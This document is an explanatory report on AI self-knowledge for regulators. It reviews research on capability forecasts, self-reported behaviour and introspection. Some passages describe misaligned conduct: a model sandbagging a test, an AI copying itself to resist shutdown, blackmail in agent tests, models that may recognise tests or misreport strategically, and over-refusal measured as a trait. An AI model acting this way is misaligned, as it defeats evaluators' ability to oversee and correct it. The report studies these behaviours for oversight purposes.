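The table suggests that stronger models know their limits better, but Barkan and colleagues mostly found no such trend. Three models, only one of them large, are too few to settle the question, and the largest is not among the most capable models of late 2026.

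### Models that underrate themselves

Alexandre Variengien tested the latest Claude and OpenAI models and found the opposite error. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, a post from 5 December labelled as quick experimental results, reports that recent models underestimate their capabilities. The yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that people can compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 placed themselves at about the same point on it. Haiku is the name of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, while Fable 5.2 is one of the two models that top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

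The models also could not identify their version or their tier within a family (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus), though they recognised the family itself, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Chat products usually give a model its name in a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message. Variengien removed the system prompt, asked "Which AI model do you think you are?" and let the models make several guesses with a probability for each.

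Variengien gave models free access to the web and to programming tools so that they could test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes that did occur came from indirect reasoning. A model would work out the latest date covered by its training data and conclude that it must have been released after that date.

### How both findings can hold

Models overestimate their chances on particular tasks, while some of the best of them underestimate their general ability. Both can be true because predicting success on a task is different from ranking oneself against others. An amateur runner may overestimate her chance of finishing a marathon in under three hours and also have no idea that her times put her among the fastest in her city, which depends partly on how fast other runners are.

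A model can forecast its success on a single coding task by reading the description and judging how hard the task looks. To estimate its rank on a general index, it needs a rough idea of which model it is, how it performs on the index's benchmarks, and how other models perform. A model that mistakes itself for one of last year's models will rank itself too low, however confident it is about the task in front of it. Rank on the index also differs from success on a given job. Hong reports that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on real work tasks, even though both top the index. A model can therefore underestimate its rank and still fail at jobs it expects to complete.

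The experiments also used different models. The newest in Barkan and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues tested models of a similar age. Variengien's are about a year newer. If a model's estimate of its own abilities comes mostly from what people have written about older systems, faster progress will leave that estimate further behind what the model can do. Overconfidence on single tasks might also have shrunk or reversed in the newest models. To find out, someone would have to ask the same model both kinds of question, with the same instructions and tools.

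### Why capability is hard to know from within

Whether a model can do a task depends on prompts, tools and further training, and the model cannot see most of these from inside a conversation. *Blind Spots* tested models with different harnesses, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Qwen3.5-9B scored about 43% on the easier benchmark with one harness and 25% with another. GLM-5.2 ranged from about 73% to 84%, and the best harness for it was the worst for Tmax-9B. A model that answers an inspector's question in a plain chat window has no information about which harness somebody will give it later.

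The number of attempts matters even more. On the easier benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B solved about 42% of tasks on a single attempt and 85% at least once in 32 attempts. Its average forecast of about 80% was far too high for one attempt and slightly too low for 32. Either success rate is a reasonable reading of what the model "can" do, and the second is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying would get.

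Other people can also change a model after it has answered. Tmax-9B, made by training Qwen3.5-9B further, solves 55% of the same tasks on a single attempt, compared with 42% for the original. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it this way, and even a perfectly accurate report from the original model would not cover the retrained version.

Success on one task is often a poor guide to success on a similar one. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, only a description of a dataset and asked them to rate how well they would predict outcomes such as flight delays or hospital readmissions from it. GPT-4o's ratings had some relation to its results, but the smaller models' ratings had almost none. The researchers learned more by running the models on the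 data, even without the right answers. A model whose predictions varied widely between rows of a table was more likely to be doing well. The models were also good at some questions about a dataset and bad at others. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between questions on the same data. So even a model that knew it had done well on one medical question would have little reason to expect to do well on another about the same data.

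People can judge their abilities by remembering which exams they passed and which jobs went wrong. A language model may have no comparable memory. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make successful behaviour more likely, but this does not require the model to keep a record of the tasks it solved. Companies now train models on millions of practice problems, many of them very hard, yet Variengien found that the models seem to have no memory of what this showed about their abilities. On this account, they rely on text about earlier AI systems, which is out of date by the time a model is released because nobody could have written about its results before it existed.

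Variengien offers this as a likely explanation but has not tested it directly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that models' descriptions of their behaviour seem to reflect a shared picture of AI assistants. It points out that nothing in the usual stages of training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A system that could look up a record of its past behaviour might give more accurate answers. Another option is to train a model on its own results. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports an experiment in which this taught models that read images their overall success rate, but not which kinds of task they found hard.

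Outside testers also have trouble measuring what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment by the evaluator METR, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Testers can at least vary the tools, the prompts and the number of attempts, and they keep the results. Models may be no worse than people at judging their own abilities. Barkan and colleagues cite research on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models usually predicted their own performance about as well as people predicted theirs, or better.

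### Which errors matter to a regulator

Underestimates of dangerous skills should worry a regulator more than overestimates, because they could get a dangerous system approved. Most of the evidence on single tasks points to overestimates, which could seem reassuring. A regulator might even treat a model's overconfidence as a safety margin, reasoning that if the model says it can't do something, it surely can't.

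This inference is unsafe, because average overconfidence does not rule out underestimates on particular tasks. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success, but 11% of the estimates for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%. If the tasks had been dangerous, a regulator would most want to know about these underestimates. Good discrimination does not rule them out, because a model can rank its tasks perfectly and still give low forecasts to all of them. Discrimination still matters more to a regulator than calibration in one respect, because a regulator who had seen the model's past results could correct forecasts that are consistently too low, but no rescaling can fix a poor ranking.

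Variengien's result is more worrying because some of the most capable models available underestimated themselves when asked a general question about their abilities, which is where an inspector would naturally start. A regulator who had learned from older models to discount their claims would make the error worse by discounting these models' claims too. How far a regulator can correct for such errors depends on how stable they are, which a later section discusses.

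Poor self-knowledge also has some advantages for a regulator. Suppose a model wants to look mediocre on a 100-question test. It expects to get 90 right if it tries, but would really get 60. To score 45, it tries on half the questions and deliberately fails the rest, so it gets about 30. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot by a wide margin in this way and that testers could probably notice. A model that underestimated itself would reveal more ability than it meant to.

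Accurate self-knowledge also makes an AI system more useful to an attacker. A failed step in a cyberattack can alert the defenders, so an agent that can accurately predict which steps it would fail is more likely to go undetected.

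## Do language models know how they will behave?

A model's forecasts of its own conduct are harder to check than its forecasts of success, because nobody wants to stage the situations that matter most. Studies of whether models can describe their own conduct seem to conflict. Models can often describe a habit they have just been trained to have, and with practice they can predict simple features of their next answer. But an ordinary model's description of its general conduct has little to do with how it behaves, especially when the description and the behavior occur in separate conversations.

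### Predicting a single answer

Much of the favourable evidence comes from earlier models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can know anything about itself that an outsider could not learn from records of its behaviour. The researchers showed models a prompt and, without letting them write out an answer, asked about the answer they would give, such as what its second letter would be, whether it would be an odd or even number, or whether it would be the option that made more money. At first the models did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, training it further on 30,000 facts about its own answers, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first.

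Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers to new kinds of prompt with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. If the record of a model's past answers contained everything needed to predict new ones, both models should have predicted equally well. The researchers then changed how GPT-4o answered by training it on another model's replies, without giving it any new facts about itself. Its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time.

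Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then read off the relevant feature. This would explain why the method failed with longer outputs. When asked how long a reply would be, whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would call the main character of a story, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction with 76.5% accuracy. The advantage was therefore limited to short answers, which an inspector can get by running the prompt.

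### Describing a trained habit

A tendency that covers many situations is closer to what a regulator wants to know. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two experiments on such tendencies. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries, without ever describing the habit. When asked how they decided between lotteries, the models called themselves risk-seeking. In the other, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts. The model could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of its choices.

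*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description. The patterns inside the model that carried the self-description were specific to the subject of the training, so a model that can describe its attitude to lotteries may not describe the rest of its behavior any more accurately.

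Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested the same ability in models that had become harmful, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (February 2026). Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as false trivia answers or insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The three researchers produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then tried to reverse it by training the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were to 320 provocative prompts, and asked the models in several ways whether they were good or evil, harmless or harmful, honest or dishonest.

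Across all 15 versions, the models' self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of their replies, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall together. The models described themselves as worse after the bad training and better after the repair.

However, the self-ratings improved more than the behaviour did. In the versions trained on false trivia, harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The repair worked well on the full-size model, but the two smaller ones stayed much more harmful than they had been at the start. An inspector who relied only on the smaller models' self-ratings would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

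The high correlation is also easier to achieve than it looks. Training had made some of the versions flagrantly harmful, so even crude self-descriptions could put all the versions in roughly the right order. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that models trained on harmful examples may learn to call themselves harmful without examining anything about themselves.

### Questionnaires and rated behaviour

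Researchers who study models as companies release them have found much weaker links between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Many earlier studies used personality questionnaires written for people, so a poor match with behaviour might only have shown that the questions did not suit a machine. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, and the answers were very stable. They fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

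To find out how the models behaved, Contreras collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these on the same five traits, and three AI models rated all of them. The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways observers could see. But the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average.

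Guardedness, meaning caution about doubtful requests, is the trait most relevant to regulators. People rated it more consistently than any other trait, yet the correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters put it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

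The study also found that using AI to check AI can be misleading. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. An inspector who relied on AI judges would have found the self-descriptions fairly trustworthy.

Models may answer surveys differently from how they hold conversations, which Contreras allows could explain part of the gap. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced this problem by matching each question to concrete situations. They rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as claims about the advice a model gives, built about 2,300 scenarios around them, and asked ten people to choose the better course of action in each. In one, a user has five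 minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-descriptions with their advice, using only scenarios that divided people so that an obvious social norm would not settle the answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also did not reliably predict which models would give more impulsive advice. The study covers only advice to users, and a model that gives rash advice might still act carefully itself.

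### One conversation or two

A person who has just promised to be careful may act carefully for a while because the promise is fresh. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. The study tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game that rewards risk up to a point, and tests of whether the model gives in to a group, whether it adjusts its stated confidence sensibly, and whether it shows unconscious-style bias when pairing social groups with stereotypes.

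Before each task the models answered one of two questionnaires. One, the Big Five, measures broad traits such as conscientiousness, which predict particular actions only weakly even in people. The other, based on the theory of planned behaviour, asked about one specific action in one specific setting, such as whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate at about 0.47 with what they go on to do.

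The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as the amount of randomness in its output, and looked at whether its behaviour changed along with its answers. The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did much better, but moving the task to a separate conversation cost them some of that power, and on one task all of it:

| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations | How well behaviour matched between the two set-ups |
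|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to a group | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column suggests why. Except in the card game, the models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable whether or not the task followed in the same conversation. Their tendency to give in to a group was not stable at all, because it depended on what else was in the conversation. After assessing a way of behaving in the questionnaire, a model tended to adopt it. The questionnaire was partly creating the behaviour it was supposed to predict, and the link between answers and behaviour disappeared once the researchers moved it to a separate conversation. Across all four tasks together, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive link between conversations. For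 one version of Qwen, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

On bias, the models' behaviour hardly changed, and their reports predicted it in the wrong direction. The more firmly a model reported an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. A regulator who took these reports at face value would be misled, though one who knew this could still learn something from them.

Companies often give their models a persona, which may make a model's account of itself more convincing without making it more accurate. When Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 character descriptions, the models' self-descriptions became steadier across conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that lacked a clear link between report and behaviour across conversations gained one, and on the confidence task the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

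### Whose behaviour does the answer describe?

A model's description of itself may match its behaviour without coming from self-knowledge, because a description of AI assistants in general would be partly right about most of them. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this possibility more broadly than any of the other studies. It covered 12 model versions from six laboratories, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and used nine sets of tests on behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and harmful conduct by AI agents.

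The researchers measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, for example how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, subject by subject. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
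| The model, given the same description but asked about AI in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Measurements of other models predicted a model's behavior better than the model's own answers did. The most advanced models at the time were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, although the margin of error leaves room for a small improvement.

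The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six sets of tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a typical AI agent. In one set of tests of dangerous tendencies, models denied the behaviour whenever the question named a particular model, whether themselves or another. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave more varied answers, which carried some information.

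Such denials could be lies, honest mistakes or trained reflexes. The researchers also questioned the models using a survey method that lets people admit to something embarrassing by saying how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. It revealed nothing that direct questions had missed. This is some evidence that the models were not hiding the truth, but the researchers say their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

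### Changing the words without the actions

All these studies compare outputs, but a model might still have a single internal tendency that shows up differently in a questionnaire and in a game. In October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues looked for such a tendency inside four small open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*). They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern, or direction, to a model's internal activity while it works. If one tendency governed both reports and actions, a direction that strengthened it should change both.

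Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people raised the models' self-reported appetite for risk in 31 of 40 tests, but never changed their behaviour more than a random direction could. Directions built from the models' own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but only weakly affected questionnaire answers. Directions built from instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to affect both behaviour and questionnaire answers, but only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as words about large quantities.

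The directions that changed reports and those that changed behaviour were almost at right angles, so moving a model along one hardly moved it along the other. Combining a direction of each kind made a model claim caution while taking more risks, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internal activity could use this to make it sound safer than it is. The study covers only risk-taking in single decisions.

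### Which self-reports hold up

The favourable and unfavourable studies differ in the kind of behaviour they test. A model fine-tuned to always take the riskier lottery has a uniform habit that one short phrase can describe. A tendency to give in to users may depend on the subject, how hard the user pushes and what came earlier in the conversation, so no short phrase will describe it well. The table of tasks above broadly fits this explanation. The specific questions lost all their predictive power on only one task, the one where behaviour had no stability between conversations.

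*Strangers to Themselves* offers a similar explanation for the success of Binder and colleagues. A model about to give a one-word answer has already computed something close to that answer, so training can teach it to report a feature of the answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users over thousands of conversations. That rate depends on the model's weights as a whole, and the model would have to learn it as it learns any other fact.

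Fine-tuning experiments also make unusually large changes. Ordinary models differ from one another in small ways, which are easily hidden when they all describe themselves as the same helpful AI assistant. Training a model on thousands of examples of insecure code makes it behave very differently from that description, and its self-description may change as well. This would explain why the same kind of question can detect a badly damaged model but fail to rank 25 normal ones.

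The steering results are harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Steering models along directions taken from their own choices barely changed what they reported, whereas Betley and colleagues changed models' reports by training them on choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* even describes an experiment in which a model learned a preference for risk through a single added direction and could still describe that preference. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen an initially weak link between models' reports and their behaviour. Nobody has yet shown how training would do this, and the models in the steering study were small.

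The wording of the question also matters. Models' answers to specific questions about their intentions predicted their behaviour where their self-reported personality traits did not, at least within one conversation. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that part of the gap between the values models state and the choices they make arises because testers force them to choose between values. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When models could answer "it depends" or say that two values mattered equally, the firm preferences that remained predicted their choices much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, and more capable models generally did better.

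But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the link fell to around zero. The improvement therefore came from leaving out questions on which models had no settled preference. Where a model's choices are available, they are usually a better guide to its behavior than its self-reports. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

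### Rare and dangerous situations

A regulator might ask whether a system would copy itself to another server if its operators were about to shut it down. The question is specific, which makes an accurate answer more likely, but in most other respects it resembles the cases where self-reports fail. The system would answer in one conversation and act in another, perhaps months later. Copying itself would probably take many steps, and would depend on details such as which tools it had, what its operators had told it and whether it suspected a test. It would also be harmful, and models describe themselves most flatteringly where harm is involved.

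The closest available evidence comes from the tests in *Strangers to Themselves* that tempt AI agents into serious misconduct such as blackmail. The models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19 when they had a description of the situation and at 0.18 when they also saw how the scenario opened. Running the same models through newly invented scenarios of a similar kind gave a correlation of 0.56. Across all the tests, however, the correlation for invented scenarios averaged only 0.14, so they are not a dependable way to predict behaviour either.

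Questions about AI in general also fail to predict a model's behaviour where models differ most. In the tests of whether agents obey an organisation's policies, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the individual model. A regulator would therefore need models that can predict their own behaviour, but when models were shown the opening of each situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22 in the two sets of tests. Several frontier models behaved so uniformly in the agent tests that there was no variation to predict, which may mean that they are safe or that they recognised the tests.

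Rare behaviours are a further problem, which rewording the question cannot solve. Suppose a system would copy itself in one of every thousand shutdowns. If an inspector asks what it would do, "I would let the operators shut me down" correctly describes 999 cases and omits the one that matters. Asking for a probability would help only if the model could tell one in a thousand from one in a million, and none of these studies suggests that it can. Testing is also difficult, because a regulator would need about 3,000 realistic trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

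Self-reports are more promising for detecting change. A regulator might ask a model to rate its own harmfulness before and after a developer retrains it, and treat a sudden rise as a reason to investigate. The results of Vaugrante and colleagues support that use, though only for damage severe enough to affect the model's behavior across many subjects. They give much less support for treating a low rating as evidence that a model is safe, since the smaller models rated themselves as nearly harmless while still giving harmful replies.

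## Can language models observe their own internal states?

Suppose a system would copy itself to another server if its operators tried to shut it down, but no test has ever triggered the attempt. If the system already represents that aim internally and can observe its own internal states, it could report the aim to an inspector who asked. The same goes for an ability that testers have failed to draw out. A regulator could learn things from such reports that tests had missed, but could not do so from a forecast of success on a coding task.

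A system that can't observe its internal states may conceal an aim without lying. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, models that act deceptively often seem to be unaware that they are doing so. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sees a danger in this because one part of a model could be doing something harmful while another part has no information about it.

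A language model's internal states are long lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes for each piece of text and passes through a stack of layers. Researchers can record and change these numbers. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about introspection in people, and some consider it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Regulators face the narrower question of whether a model's report about an internal state depends on that state. The report could depend on it whether or not the model is conscious.

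### Four criteria

Models describe their internal states fluently whether or not they can observe them, because their training text is full of people describing their own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey therefore sets four conditions a report must meet to count as introspective.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the state is true. | A model claims to know something it does not know. |
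| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would be different too. | A model correctly says that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, but only because its training taught it to say so. |
| Internality | The state influences the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. | A model notices that its earlier replies were strange and concludes that someone has jailbroken it. |
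| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before or while describing it. | Researchers stimulate a pattern that makes the word "love" likely. The model starts its answer with "I am thinking about", and "love" simply comes out next. |

Models' explanations of their own reasoning can fail even the first condition. Scientific American reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had solved an equation, it gave a textbook explanation that did not match its internal process. Claude had no obvious motive to lie about arithmetic, so this was probably an honest mistake. Its training text contains many explanations of how people are taught to solve equations and very few of how a neural network does it. Lindsey commented that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either. But an inspector who asks an AI agent why it deleted a file could likewise get a standard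 reason for deleting files, one that played no part in the decision.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. He asks the model a question whose answer the stimulated pattern cannot produce by itself. A pattern for "love" might push a model to say "love", but it should not push the model to say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

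### Concept injection

The experiment built on this idea puts a known pattern into a model and asks whether the model notices. It works as follows.

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a list of numbers, v, that stands for the concept of dust.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and that he will do so in some trials but not in others. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
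3. In the injection trials, he adds the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it. If h stands for the original activations, the new ones are h + αv, where α sets the strength. The text the model reads is the same in every trial.
4. Another language model grades the reply. A trial succeeds only if the reply is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept.

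This design deals with most of the problems in the table. The researcher knows what he injected, so he can check the report's accuracy. He changed the state himself, so a change in the report must have come from that intervention. If the model answers before it mentions dust, it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. In one successful trial, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting.

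Most trials failed. If the injection was weak, the model usually did not detect it. If it was strong, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of it. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm, although nobody had mentioned an ocean. The denial was false, but nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything. The part of the process that produced the denial seems to have lacked information that was already shaping the next sentence.

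To check whether injections simply make models say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer was no. Injections did not raise the rate of "yes" answers. But the results depended on telling the model what to look for. When he asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign that the model had noticed the injected concept.

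Another of his experiments tested whether models use their internal states to judge their own intentions. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it, and when he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. He then repeated the trial, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions did depend on its internal state, as grounding requires, but this also meant that the researcher could change that state and lead the model to give a false account in apparent good faith.

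### Noticing without identifying

Outside researchers cannot inject patterns into Claude, because Anthropic does not release its weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of replies for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

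When Qwen guessed the injected concept wrongly, which it did 4,733 times, about three quarters of its guesses were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concepts and tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. When the researchers told Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a 97% probability. They conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it was. On this account, correct guesses happen because injecting a concept makes the model more likely to talk about it, not because the model has observed it.

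If this is right, a model may reliably detect that something is happening inside it, but its explanation of what is happening adds little. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described human introspection similarly in 1977, as a real signal followed by an invented explanation.

Even the model's report that a thought has been injected is less reliable than the lack of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say it of itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and 16% of its coherent replies agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injections into itself more often than it made these other claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the effect.

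Models can also carry a signal of an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied any injection. The logit lens, a technique that estimates what a model would say if it stopped at an intermediate layer, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered no. The middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection.

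These denials are hard to classify as lies or honest mistakes. The first section defined what a system "holds to be true" as the information that guides the rest of its output. A signal that fades before it reaches the output guides very little, so the denial may be honest even though the model contained the correct answer. A regulator with access to the model's internals could read the signal directly, but one who only asked questions would get a sincere but false "no", and would have to know which extra information to supply to get a better answer.

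### Could an outsider have known?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the most thorough case against reading these results as introspection. They require a report to pass two tests. It must involve privileged access, meaning nobody could produce the same report from the input alone. It must also come from second-order computation, meaning the model represents something *about* its own states and does not merely use them. Every answer a model gives uses its internal states. For example, a model uses its activations to label a film review as negative, but nobody would say it has observed them.

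Some well-known experiments fail the test of privileged access. In one, researchers sorted short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I hated her", into two groups according to how a Llama model's activations responded. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new ones. It had apparently learned a pattern in the sentences, which an outsider could learn too, rather than read its own states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the encoded words, before any of the model's processing, and these did as well as the model or better. When Singh's team made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

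Another experiment asked models to predict how they would answer when a prompt contradicted what they had learned in training, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. A classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple facts, such as how common a name is, explain much of the result.

Concept injection does not have this weakness, because the text stays the same and an outsider learns nothing from reading it. But in Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer does not show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put an odd instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X."

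| Trial | A detector of anything unusual would report | A monitor of tampering would report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Nothing |
| Concept injected into the activations | Something odd | Tampering |
| Odd instruction in the prompt | Something odd | No tampering |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only possible answers were an injection or nothing, but they also labeled the odd instructions as injections. Singh and colleagues then added "a manipulated prompt" as a third answer, and the models still could not tell injections from odd instructions. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-way version.

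In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a standard that suits a regulator better. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found that the models could seem to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. For instance, a model that has just written something erratic might guess that its temperature is high, but so might anyone who reads the text. An inspector who can get the same information from the outside with no more computation gains nothing by asking the model.

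### The replies on both sides

Defenders of introspection can answer that the three-way test asks for too much. People often notice that they feel anxious without knowing whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee, and we still say that they have noticed their anxiety. Singh and colleagues concede that, in principle, a real monitor of internal states might register what a state is like without registering where it came from. They conclude only that success in the original experiment is not evidence of introspection, not that models lack it, and they think developers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of trial apart. They also could not run their version of the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

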